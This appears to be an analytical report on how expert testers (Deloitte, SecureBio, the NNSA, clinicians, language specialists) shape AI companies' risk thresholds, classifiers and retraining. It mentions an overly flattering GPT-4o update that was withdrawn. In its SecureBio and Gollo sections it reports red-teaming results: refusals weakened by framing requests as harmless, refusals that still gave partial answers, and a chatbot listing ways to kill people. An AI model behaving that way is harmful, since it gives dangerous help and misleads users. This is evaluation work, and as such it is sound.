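Anthropic faced this kind of doubt in May 2025, as it prepared to release Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model without safeguards. Specialists at Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also questioned the models for three days and wrote a report on whether release without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk.

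Anthropic published these results alongside others from tests that it had developed with outside specialists:

| Evidence | Anthropic's guideline | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Risk acceptable up to 2.8 times the internet-only score; significant additional risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Deloitte's expert report | No fixed threshold | Substantially increased risk in some areas | Some improvement, but not enough to increase harm |
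| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules out concern; above 80% indicates ASL-3 | 83% and 72% | 55% and 63.5% |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on more than 80% of questions (27 of 33) | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |

Opus 4's result in the planning trial was below the 2.8 guideline, but close enough that Anthropic said it could not rule out ASL-3. Uncertainty in the scores helps to explain why. The internet-only group averaged 25 per cent and the Opus 4 group 63 per cent, each with a margin of 13 percentage points. If the internet-only group's true average had been 12 per cent, the Opus 4 group's score would have been more than five times as high. However, every participant's plan contained critical failures.

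Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards and kept Sonnet 4 at the existing level. The two models scored the same on the knowledge questions, so Anthropic based the decision on the other evidence, including the experts' written judgement. It added classifiers that check inputs and outputs in real time, wider monitoring, a bug bounty and more than 100 security controls to protect the model from theft. It also said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold.

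This is one of the clearest cases of expert testing contributing to stronger safeguards. However, the effect of Deloitte's report is impossible to isolate, because the virology tasks and the planning trial supported the same conclusion. Anthropic had also said when it launched its previous model that it might soon need these protections.

### How nineteen scientists' scores became a threshold

OpenAI uses experts' test scores to set what it calls indicative thresholds. These are guidelines that inform the classification without deciding it automatically. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, includes a test of whether a model can find mistakes in published laboratory procedures. The company set the threshold and applied it as follows:

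1. OpenAI prepared 108 questions. Each describes a procedure that contains a serious error and the failed result, then asks how to fix it.
2. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience took the test to provide a human comparison.
3. OpenAI used the 80th percentile of their scores, 54 per cent, as the threshold. In a group of 19, that is roughly the fourth- or fifth-best score.
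4. Astra scored 41 per cent.
5. OpenAI counted Astra's refusals as correct answers, because the model may know an answer that it declines to give. This raised the score to 45 per cent.
6. Astra remained below 54 per cent, so this test did not suggest High capability.

Astra passed the thresholds on the other three tests, and OpenAI treated it as High.

| Test | Source of the threshold | Threshold | Astra | Astra with refusals counted as correct |
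|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | About the 80th percentile of 36 experts | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published procedures | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge rarely written down | Score from the experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished procedures | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

One of these results depended on how OpenAI scored refusals. On the test of practical knowledge, Astra was well below the threshold until OpenAI counted its refusals as correct, which added about 16 correct answers out of 60 questions. OpenAI calls the adjusted score a conservative upper bound. This makes sense for a safety test, but it also makes a model that refuses more often appear more capable.

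Whether Astra passed also depends on which human score it was compared with. In its 2025 system cards, OpenAI described the 54 per cent baseline on published procedures as a "consensus" score and gave the median expert score as 42 per cent. The Astra card calls the same 54 per cent the 80th percentile. If OpenAI had used the median, Astra's adjusted score would have passed. Astra could have passed two, three or all four tests, depending on how OpenAI handled refusals and which of the two baselines it chose.

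Companies can also set different thresholds for the same test, as they do for the virology problems from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Anthropic counts a result as notable when a model reaches 22.1 per cent, the average expert score, whereas OpenAI uses 31 per cent. Recent models exceed both figures, so the difference no longer affects the result. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four High tests because they may now be too easy for models.

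For its higher "Critical" threshold, OpenAI asks whether a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new biological threat, or could complete the whole process without human intervention. Experts' opinions can replace their test scores in this assessment. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help set preliminary thresholds for three new prediction tests. Astra fell below all three, and below the threshold on an older test that OpenAI kept. OpenAI said the thresholds were difficult to set and that it expected to revise them.

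### SecureBio's assessments before release

SecureBio, whose testers include virologists and microbiologists, also carries out independent evaluations of OpenAI's models before release.

Eight members of its AI group tested a helpful-only ChatGPT agent. They found it about as capable as o3 on tasks that required little searching, but better at combining information from many sources. Two virologists spent about ten hours on manual tests and found that the model could handle several parts of a complex request in one conversation. During the assessment, the product changed and began answering after about 15 seconds instead of searching at length, and its scores on two tests fell below o3's. Those scores may therefore be a poor measure of what the agent could do when it worked normally.

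SecureBio found GPT-5 broadly similar to o3, and the version with safeguards refused every prompt in SecureBio's longer tests. In April 2026, after a week with two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, SecureBio reported more mixed results. The second version outscored every human expert on the virology test. Three scientists with PhDs also spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversations with the models and found the refusals fairly robust overall.

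Some refusals still contained useful help. SecureBio reported that the model sometimes declined a request, offered a safer alternative, then went on to answer much of the original question. Testers could also weaken some refusals by presenting a request as harmless. Filters for biological content were off during the assessment, so the public product might have blocked these answers. SecureBio had not systematically tested jailbreaks, and it remained concerned that the model could help experts with sophisticated planning.

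This finding gave OpenAI a specific behaviour to correct and retest. In September, OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's assessment of Astra listed refusal behaviour among the subjects tested but gave no result for it. The summary included Astra's score on the virology test, SecureBio's highest so far, but didn't show whether Astra's refusals still contained partial answers.

The same summary shows why expert review can matter after an automatic score. One of Astra's answers was the first to earn full marks on both parts of a test about evading safety checks on DNA orders. SecureBio's experts then reviewed it, found possible problems with its efficiency and reliability, and were uncertain whether it would work in practice.

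### From nuclear red teaming to a classifier

Nuclear weapons present an unusual problem because the people who can judge a model's answer may not be free to explain their judgement. Anthropic does not test its models for nuclear risks itself. Since 2024 it has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. The NNSA gives Anthropic only general results and guidance, and Anthropic publishes none of the evaluation results.

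After a year of red teaming Claude in a secure environment, NNSA staff wrote a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency kept the list's level of secrecy low enough to share it with Anthropic, so it could pass on its expertise without handing over the most sensitive findings.

Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. It then used examples from the NNSA to generate hundreds of synthetic test prompts, so it did not have to share users' conversations with the government. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's labels matched the expected ones, and Anthropic refined the system in response. Companies struggle to tell a legitimate nuclear researcher from someone who wants to build a bomb, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), and the classifier was meant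 to address this difficulty.

In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* puts the number of test prompts at more than 300. For 300 prompts, these rates work out to about 80 harmless prompts and 220 concerning ones, of which the classifier missed about 11.

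Eighty harmless prompts are too few to establish a very low rate of false alarms. Even if none of the 80 caused a false alarm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4 per cent. As with GPT-4o's voice classifier, false alarms could also outnumber correct ones because real cases are rare.

The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic began using it on a share of real conversations. It flagged some discussions of news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these discussions as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic did not publish error rates for real use.

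Even with these gaps, it is easier to trace how the experts' findings led to a safeguard here than in White's case. Anthropic says the indicators came from the NNSA's red teaming and the classifier came from those indicators. Outsiders cannot check whether the classifier covers the agency's most serious findings, because they remain secret.

### Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold?

Both companies decide whether a model has crossed a threshold by making an overall judgement from test scores and other evidence. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on the system card, points out that the product performed similarly to earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had not treated as High. If similar scores can lead to different classifications, a company has considerable freedom to choose the one it prefers, and outside experts cannot know in advance what result would change its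 decision.

OpenAI replies that a series of small improvements can carry a model across a threshold even when no single step looks important. Its earlier models had been close to High, and it chose to act before it had definitive evidence. Anthropic gives a similar reason for its decision on Opus 4, saying that improving results meant it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to develop weapons. A strict pass mark could have delayed safeguards in both cases.

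These are good reasons to use judgement when it leads to more protection. Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 is harder to assess, because judgement supported the less serious classification. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model distinguishes two levels of biological and chemical capability. A model at CB-1 can give significant help with known weapons, while one at CB-2 could replace the rare human expertise needed to develop new ones.

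Anthropic treated Opus 5 as CB-1, though it acknowledged that it was hard to be fully confident about that threshold, and decided that the model had not reached CB-2. On automated biology tests, Opus 5 performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model overall, and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic still judged Opus 5 to be weaker in biology because the model spent too long checking its own work and misjudged what mattered in a task. In the card's detailed example, a protein-design project, Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs requested, while two attempts by an early version of Opus 5 both failed.

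Three attempts at one project are limited evidence, but they reveal something that short tests can miss. Anthropic argues that timed tests may not capture how useful a model is in real research, and that even experienced scientists struggle to get a model's best work, which is also a reason to ask outside experts. Anthropic ran no expert red teaming or human trials in biology for Opus 5, explaining that the model was no more capable than Mythos 5 and that such expensive work was unlikely to change its assessment. The card therefore contains no new expert conclusion about the model's biological risks, although several of its automated tests came from earlier work with SecureBio, Deloitte and other specialists.

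Anthropic also argues that exactly where a threshold lies matters less once the necessary safeguards are in place. This is persuasive for CB-1, because Opus 5 already had the corresponding protections. It is less persuasive for CB-2, where Anthropic judged that Opus 5 had not crossed the threshold and kept the same level of protection as for the previous Opus model.

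## What happened to clinicians' findings?

The capability thresholds that made biologists' judgements influential apply to catastrophic risks. Companies have no comparable threshold for deciding what to do when a chatbot misreads an X-ray or reassures a patient who should be in hospital. OpenAI has responded to clinicians with a printed warning, new evaluations and retraining, and the amount of public evidence for each response varies.

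### A warning about medical images

In 2023 medically trained red teamers tested GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that could read pictures. They considered the needs of both patients seeking advice and professionals. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that the model sometimes interpreted a medical image correctly and then gave a wrong answer to the same question.

One of the published errors was that GPT-4V could mix up left and right when reading a scan. Doctors view scans as if the patient were facing them, so the right side of the picture shows the left side of the body. If GPT-4V placed a collapsed lung on the wrong side, a doctor who trusted it might treat the healthy lung.

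OpenAI concluded that the current version was not "fit for performing any medical function". The card's discussion of medical advice mentions no retraining or filter. OpenAI did more about another finding in the same card. Red teamers showed that early versions made stereotyped guesses about people in photographs, and the company made the model refuse requests for such guesses. It could have blocked questions about scans too, but the model would then have refused many harmless ones.

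Clinicians outside the company also tested the model. For *GPT-4V(ision) Unsuitable for Clinical Care and Education* (2024), two senior surgical residents and an internal medicine physician rated its answers about medical images. A heart-rhythm specialist and a dermatologist joined them in rating answers about images in their own fields. The raters judged whether the advice was correct, whether it was dangerous, and whether they would let a medical student learn from it. They concluded that the model was unsuitable for clinical care and education.

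OpenAI's later products have a narrower limit. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a section of ChatGPT where users could connect their medical records, upload photos and files, and ask about test results. The company described it as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Explaining a blood test is arguably a medical function, so OpenAI was now encouraging some of what its 2023 warning had ruled out. That warning covered only the version current at the time, and the models had improved a great deal since.

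When OpenAI began rolling the feature out to US adults in July 2026, *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) told users that ChatGPT could make mistakes and did not replace medical professionals. On its help page for ChatGPT for Clinicians, a separate product for verified professionals, OpenAI makes clinicians responsible for all care decisions and tells them to check information as appropriate. Unlike the 2023 warning, which was a judgement about the model, these notices mostly tell users how to behave.

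None of this shows whether OpenAI corrected the left-right error. The vision tests in the GPT-6 Astra system card measure how safely the model handles disallowed requests that include images, so a model could pass all of them and still confuse a patient's left lung with the right.

### How doctors' criteria become a score

Clinicians' findings about written medical advice are easier to trace, because OpenAI has published a test that physicians helped to write. HealthBench, released in May 2025, contains 5,000 realistic conversations about health, each ending with a message that the model must answer. Physicians wrote a rubric, or marking scheme, for each conversation. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a Chinese medical benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

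TechRound explains that a criterion can be worth up to 10 points, or carry a penalty if meeting it would harm the user. Another language model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria the answer meets. The score is the answer's points minus its penalties, divided by the most points it could earn.

The invented rubric below illustrates the arithmetic, using the family doctor's question about calcium and levothyroxine. The first answer is the one the doctor reported, which said the patient could take both tablets together. The second gives the correct advice but keeps the fictitious guideline.

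| Criterion | Points available | Reported answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient not to take the tablets together | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Recommends a gap of about four hours | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Explains that calcium reduces absorption | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Suggests a routine, such as calcium with dinner | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Suggests asking a pharmacist about other medicines | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses plain language | 2 | 2 | 2 |
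| Cites a guideline that does not exist | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| **Total** | **30** | **−6** | **12** |
| **Score** | | **0** | **12 ÷ 30 = 0.40** |

This method lets strengths make up for weaknesses. An answer that cited a guideline that does not exist but met every other criterion would still score 22 out of 30, or 0.73. The last criterion is also the hardest to mark. The grading model can find the four-hour gap by reading the answer, but it needs outside knowledge to recognise an invented source.

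Long answers have an advantage because they have more chances to meet a criterion. OpenAI therefore adjusts the scores for length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes another developer's medical model, gives the formula:

adjusted score = s − c × (ℓ − 2,000)

Here *s* is the original score between 0 and 1, *ℓ* is the length of the answer in characters, and *c* is a constant for each test. For HealthBench Professional, a newer test based on clinicians' own work, *c* is 0.0000294. If the second calcium answer were 3,000 characters long, its score would drop by 0.0294, from 0.40 to about 0.37. An answer shorter than 2,000 characters gains points.

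### What the 2026 scores show

HealthBench Professional covers consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. Physicians wrote its conversations. In the Astra card, OpenAI reported these length-adjusted scores out of 100:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
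|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (difficult conversations) | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus (criteria validated by at least two physicians) | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |

Astra scored 4.2 points higher than Sol on HealthBench Professional after OpenAI adjusted the scores for length, and 4.1 points higher before. The adjustment made little difference because both models wrote answers of about 3,200 characters. These figures use Astra's corrected results, which OpenAI released 19 days after publishing the card because it had set up the original evaluation incorrectly.

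On the older HealthBench, Astra improved by only 1.3 points. OpenAI believes the best models are approaching the test's noise ceiling, where differences in score depend more on the test than on the quality of the answers. The ceiling can be as low as about 60 because a rubric contains the preferences of particular doctors, and even an excellent answer will leave out something that one of them wanted. OpenAI now recommends HealthBench Professional for comparing the strongest models, and says that gains on it have predicted gains on OpenAI's other, unpublished tests much better than gains on the older HealthBench have.

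Scores from different years are also hard to compare. In a 2025 chart that did not adjust for length, OpenAI reported HealthBench scores of 32.0 for GPT-4o and 67.2 for GPT-5's reasoning model. A year later, Astra's unadjusted score was 56.9. It seems unlikely that OpenAI's flagship became so much worse at medicine while improving on the professional test. Astra's answers averaged only 1,760 characters, so brevity probably explains some of the difference.

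Because HealthBench is public, companies can use a doctor's criterion even if they never hired her. The KMed developers ran HealthBench Professional on rival models without extended reasoning and reported adjusted scores of 59.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Their figure for Sol is close to OpenAI's. A public benchmark partly solves the problem Longpre and Appel raised, that people who report a flaw often tell only one developer.

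A doctor still cannot tell from an average over thousands of criteria what happened to her finding. Astra could have scored 64.7 whether its answer about calcium was right or wrong. OpenAI's card does not report results for individual conversations, but the doctor could find out by running the conversation herself.

OpenAI has given some evidence that physicians' criteria help improve its models as well as evaluate them. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how doctors review example answers, identify failures and define better behaviour, and how researchers turn this feedback into rubrics. By June 2026 the doctors had reviewed more than 700,000 answers. OpenAI credited this work and general advances in its models for better health answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users.

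To test the result, OpenAI asked one group of physicians to write their own answers to health questions, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A second group compared these with answers from several models, across 3,500 responses, and rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher than the physicians'. OpenAI also reported that the share of ChatGPT's health responses flagged by its automated monitors for a possible factual error had fallen by 71 per cent in two months. Both results suggest real improvement, but neither shows how much of it came from the physicians' contribution rather than from other changes between models.

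### Writing a test and trying to break a model

Most of the doctors in OpenAI's accounts wrote criteria or rated answers, which is different from red teaming. A physician writing a rubric starts with a question and describes a good reply, while a red teamer looks for a question the model will fail. A rubric can catch a fault like GPT-4V's confusion of left and right only after somebody has thought to ask about it.

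OpenAI likewise classes its Global Physician Network as an advisory group, but advising and red teaming overlap. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, some HealthBench conversations came from people trying to provoke failures, and others were synthetic. A failure found by a red teamer could therefore have become a permanent test question, although an outsider would struggle to trace the question back to that person.

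Doctors have also red-teamed OpenAI's products. When OpenAI (2026) introduced ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version for hospitals, it said that "multiple rounds of physician-led red teaming" had helped it tune the model's behaviour and its retrieval of trustworthy information. It did not say how many physicians took part, how many faults they found or how many it fixed. Before the July launch of Health in ChatGPT, physicians tested it "extensively", and OpenAI ran separate exercises to see whether other connected services could expose users' medical information. OpenAI said it used the findings from those exercises to strengthen its protections, but again did not describe any individual finding.

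The doctors who wrote tests therefore left a much fuller public record than the red teamers did. Anyone can inspect the doctors' criteria and compare scores, but the red teamers' results appear mainly as a sentence in a product announcement.

### Retraining ChatGPT to respond to distress

In October 2025, OpenAI published its most detailed account of clinicians helping to retrain a model. It had updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October to respond better to psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance, in which a user becomes attached to the chatbot at the expense of other people or obligations.

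OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The same share of the 900 million weekly users the company reported four months later would be about 1.35 million people a week.

More than 170 of the nearly 300 clinicians in the Global Physician Network took part, all of them psychiatrists, psychologists or primary care practitioners. Each did at least one of four things: write ideal responses, analyse the model's answers, rate the safety of answers from different models, or advise on the general approach. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired behaviour and reviewed its definitions with outside experts. It then used the guides to train the model and measure the result.

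The clinicians compared more than 1,800 responses from the new GPT-5 model and earlier models. OpenAI also ran automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area to measure how often the model followed its guides.

| Area | Responses in the clinicians' comparison | Fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o, according to clinicians | Automated score, previous GPT-5 | Automated score, new GPT-5 |
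|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related conditions | 677 | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 507 | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The automated tests compared the October model with the GPT-5 model from August, so they come closer to measuring the effect of the update. The clinicians compared the October model with the older GPT-4o, so their ratings are good evidence that the answers had improved, but not of how much the October training contributed.

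The automated scores probably exaggerate the change. OpenAI had built the tests around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. A new model tested on cases an old one got wrong will usually look better, even if it makes just as many mistakes elsewhere. OpenAI also estimated that undesired responses in real use had fallen by 65 to 80 per cent, but warned that such rare conversations were difficult to detect and measure.

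When clinicians judged whether a response was desirable, they agreed with each other 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Two people guessing at random between two equally likely options would agree half the time. That is enough agreement to detect a large improvement. But an automated score of 97 per cent measures compliance with OpenAI's guides, and clinicians would dispute a fair number of the individual verdicts, so the score does not show that care is near-perfect.

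Results on other tests were mixed. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the new model improved on nearly all the company's tests for disallowed content. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46 to 44 per cent and the rate of invented answers rose from 49 to 52 per cent. The addendum does not link these small changes to the mental-health training.

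Clinicians were one of several influences on OpenAI. The company had withdrawn an overly flattering GPT-4o update that spring, and *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, 2026) mentions lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health that a California court was coordinating. OpenAI might have retrained the model even without its clinical advisers. Their contribution is clearest in the content of the training, because some of them wrote the responses that OpenAI considered ideal.

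### Testing whole conversations

OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for future models. Eleven months later, the Astra card included tests for both, as well as for self-harm. The clinicians' work therefore led to a lasting evaluation as well as a single round of training.

In the earlier tests, the model wrote the next reply in a fixed conversation. In the 2026 version, a simulated user responds to the model's replies, so each conversation can develop differently. OpenAI designs these users to be realistic but adversarial. A test of one reply could miss a model that answers the first sign of a delusion well but begins to agree with it twenty messages later.

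OpenAI now checks every reply in a conversation and reports the percentage that comply with its policies. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. But a model that gives 19 safe replies and one that encourages a suicidal user still scores 95 per cent for that conversation. The share of conversations with no unsafe replies would be a stricter test and would mean more to a clinician.

Clinicians also helped shape safety summaries, short notes that carry warning signs from one ChatGPT conversation into later ones. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* introduced the feature in May 2026. Without these notes, ChatGPT could treat a worrying request as harmless even though the user had mentioned wanting to hurt someone in an earlier chat. Psychiatrists and psychologists helped OpenAI decide when to create a summary, how much earlier context it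 might need and how long the model should consider that context.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses across several conversations improved by 39 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52 per cent in cases involving harm to others. It did not publish the rates before and after, so the number of remaining unsafe responses is unknown.

Other companies have used clinical advice in similar ways. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes work with ThroughLine, a crisis support organisation, on how Claude should respond to people who mention self-harm. Anthropic passed the advice to its training team so that Claude would not simply refuse to talk. Google had clinicians write example answers to tune Med-PaLM, a medical model it presented in 2022, and asked clinicians to rate the results. Med-PaLM was a specialised research model, so that work is weaker evidence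 of what happens when a doctor complains about Google's consumer chatbot.

### Clinicians whom no company recruited

Some clinicians test models without an invitation and publish what they find. For *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, Chang and colleagues (2025) brought together 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals to stress-test ChatGPT with realistic medical cases. Six medically trained reviewers then checked the answers for problems with safety, privacy, accuracy and bias.

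The team used 376 prompts. Reviewers judged 25.8 per cent of GPT-3.5's answers inappropriate, compared with 16 per cent for GPT-4 and 17.8 per cent for GPT-4 with internet access. About half of the problems were invented or inaccurate content, according to a later review, *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*. People often triggered such content by asking indirectly and in an assertive tone.

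Chang and colleagues later gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released after the event. It answered 20.4 per cent of them inappropriately, which was no better than GPT-4. Later models also gave inappropriate answers to 21.5 per cent of the prompts that GPT-3.5 had answered appropriately, so a company that retested only the old failures would miss these new ones.

OpenAI may not have seen the findings before it trained GPT-4o, so the model's result is not evidence that the company ignored them. The team published its prompts as a benchmark, which OpenAI and its competitors can use to check their current models. OpenAI has not published any change that refers to the exercise, so the outcome belongs under "nothing visible".

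### The emergency test of ChatGPT Health

A more prominent outside study appeared in February 2026, less than seven weeks after OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the product could judge how urgently a patient needed care. The team, based mainly at Mount Sinai in New York, wrote 60 short cases and ran each in 16 versions, producing 960 responses. The versions varied details such as the patient's race and sex or whether a relative played down the symptoms.

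For each case, ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to an emergency department. Three physicians had set the correct answers. ChatGPT Health chose a less urgent option in 52 per cent of the cases the physicians considered clear emergencies. It also recommended seeing a doctor in 65 per cent of the cases where the patient could have stayed at home.

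The 52 per cent figure comes from 33 errors in 64 responses to only four cases. Two described the same asthma attack, with and without test results, and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The asthma cases accounted for 28 of the errors. In one explanation, ChatGPT Health identified an early sign that the patient was not breathing adequately, then played it down. In a supplementary test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reactions, it made no such errors in 128 responses.

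The study also found a fault in a ChatGPT Health safeguard, a banner directing people to a suicide crisis line. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when a 27-year-old patient described thoughts of taking pills, but in none when the same patient's message included normal laboratory results. In further cases, the banner was more reliable for a patient who had not identified a suicide method than for those who had, the reverse of what clinicians would want.

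In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues questioned how much of the emergency result came from the test itself. Ramaswamy and colleagues had required ChatGPT Health to answer with a letter from A to D and not let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro's team, which included physicians, gave the original cases to six other models in several formats. They could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in Australia.

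With the original instructions, the six models underestimated the urgency of the four emergency cases in 17 per cent of responses. When the models replied in their own words to a more natural message, the figure rose to 50 per cent, but all of these underestimates recommended same-day care, which the scoring system counted as less urgent than an emergency department. Many answers also told patients to seek emergency care if particular signs appeared. For a separate asthma case written by the team, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely.

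This criticism makes the 52 per cent figure a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health would fail people in emergencies. The asthma error could still be harmful, since a patient who should go to hospital now could lose valuable time waiting for an appointment. The replication did not test the crisis banner, so the original finding about it stands. A company that received both papers would have good reason to fix the banner first and to examine the asthma answers in ordinary conversations before retraining the model.

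OpenAI said in a June 2026 post that GPT-5.5 Instant was better at recognising when someone might need urgent care, and that physicians had found fewer missed warning signs in its answers. It repeated the claim about urgent care in July, when it opened the health feature to more Americans. Neither announcement mentions the Mount Sinai study or the banner. The company may have acted on the study, or its own physicians may already have been working on the problem.

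A later outside test gives some reason for optimism. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency of high-risk breathing problems in 4 of 50 responses, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. The test used different cases and the general chatbot rather than the health product, so comparing ChatGPT's 8 per cent with Mount Sinai's 52 per cent does not measure improvement. A proper retest would run the original asthma and suicide cases on the current health product. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) says the team plans to evaluate updated versions.

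## What happened to findings from lawyers and from regional and language experts?

Roya Pakzad, who runs Taraaz, a nonprofit that studies technology and human rights, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI in English and Farsi. She looked for racial preferences, gendered answers and religious bias, particularly about head coverings. She told Murgia that the model's answers contained overt stereotypes about marginalised communities, even in later versions. A higher proportion of the names, numbers and events in its answers were also made up in Farsi than in English.

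Boru Gollo, a Nairobi lawyer and the team's only African tester, reported that the model gave prejudiced answers when he asked about particular groups. At one point, he said, it "acted like a white person talking to me". OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 could still be biased. Murgia reports no response from the company about Farsi.

Anyone who reads Farsi can check whether a person or event in an answer exists. Stereotypes are harder to test for, because people first have to agree on what a fair answer would look like. The lack of such agreement could explain why cultural bias has lasted. If it does, companies should have found it easier to correct the invented facts in Farsi than the bias.

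### Later tests in Farsi

Pakzad continued to test models independently. The Mozilla Foundation's profile *Roya Pakzad* describes her project as a dataset and website for evaluating models that serve refugees and migrants in their own languages.

In 2025 Taraaz worked with linguists from Respond Crisis Translation, which provides language help to asylum seekers and other migrants. Eight of them made 655 evaluations of answers from GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small, from the French company Mistral. The questions were ones refugees ask about subjects such as asylum, healthcare and school enrolment. According to Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation*, all three models gave less accurate and less practical answers in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Kurdish than in English. The gaps in accuracy were largest for Kurdish and Pashto, and a Kurdish linguist described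 some of the output as "complete nonsense".

In one scenario, a person without immigration papers had chest pain, night sweats and weight loss and could not see a doctor. In English, Gemini sometimes refused to list herbal remedies and advised the person to get medical care, but in the other languages it always listed them. In another scenario, a model answering in Farsi advised a political refugee to contact the Iranian embassy, which could put the refugee in danger.

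A smaller study, *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, compared Farsi with English directly. Pakzad and Daniel Nissani of Mozilla.ai, which develops open-source AI tools, gave the same three models 30 questions in each language. One author, a fluent Farsi speaker with experience of refugee issues, scored the answers from 1 (harmful) to 5 (safe and in line with a written policy). FlowJudge, an automated grading model, also scored them. The table gives FlowJudge's scores with the policy written in English.

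| Model | Human score, Farsi | Human score, English | FlowJudge score, Farsi | FlowJudge score, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.31 | 4.53 | 4.72 | 4.83 |
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 3.93 | 4.56 | 4.16 |
| Mistral Small | 3.55 | 4.10 | 4.65 | 4.20 |

The human scores were lower in Farsi for all three models. The gaps are modest, and one person's scores for 30 answers are not enough to establish their size. The policy covered tone, safety and discrimination as well as accuracy, so this was not a direct retest of the invented facts that Pakzad had reported to OpenAI. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and OpenAI's current models may do better. Still, the linguists and the bilingual scorer both found that answers were worse in Farsi.

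FlowJudge scored GPT-4o and Mistral Small higher in Farsi than in English, while human evaluators scored them lower in Farsi. A company that relied on this grader would have concluded that its model's Farsi answers needed less attention than its English ones.

Companies could now retest the invented facts more directly. *PerHalluEval*, by Hosseini, Hosseini and colleagues, is a benchmark for hallucinations, or invented content, in Persian (Farsi) answers to questions and summaries of texts. A company could run it on successive models, much as OpenAI does with HealthBench.

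### What OpenAI removed after Gollo's tests

*From Google To Nvidia, Tech Giants Have Hired Hackers* (Shrivastava, 2023) reports that OpenAI hired Gollo a month before it launched ChatGPT to test GPT-3.5, and later GPT-4, for stereotypes about Africans and Muslims. He got the chatbot to list ways to kill a Nigerian. According to Shrivastava, OpenAI removed that response before releasing the chatbot to the public.

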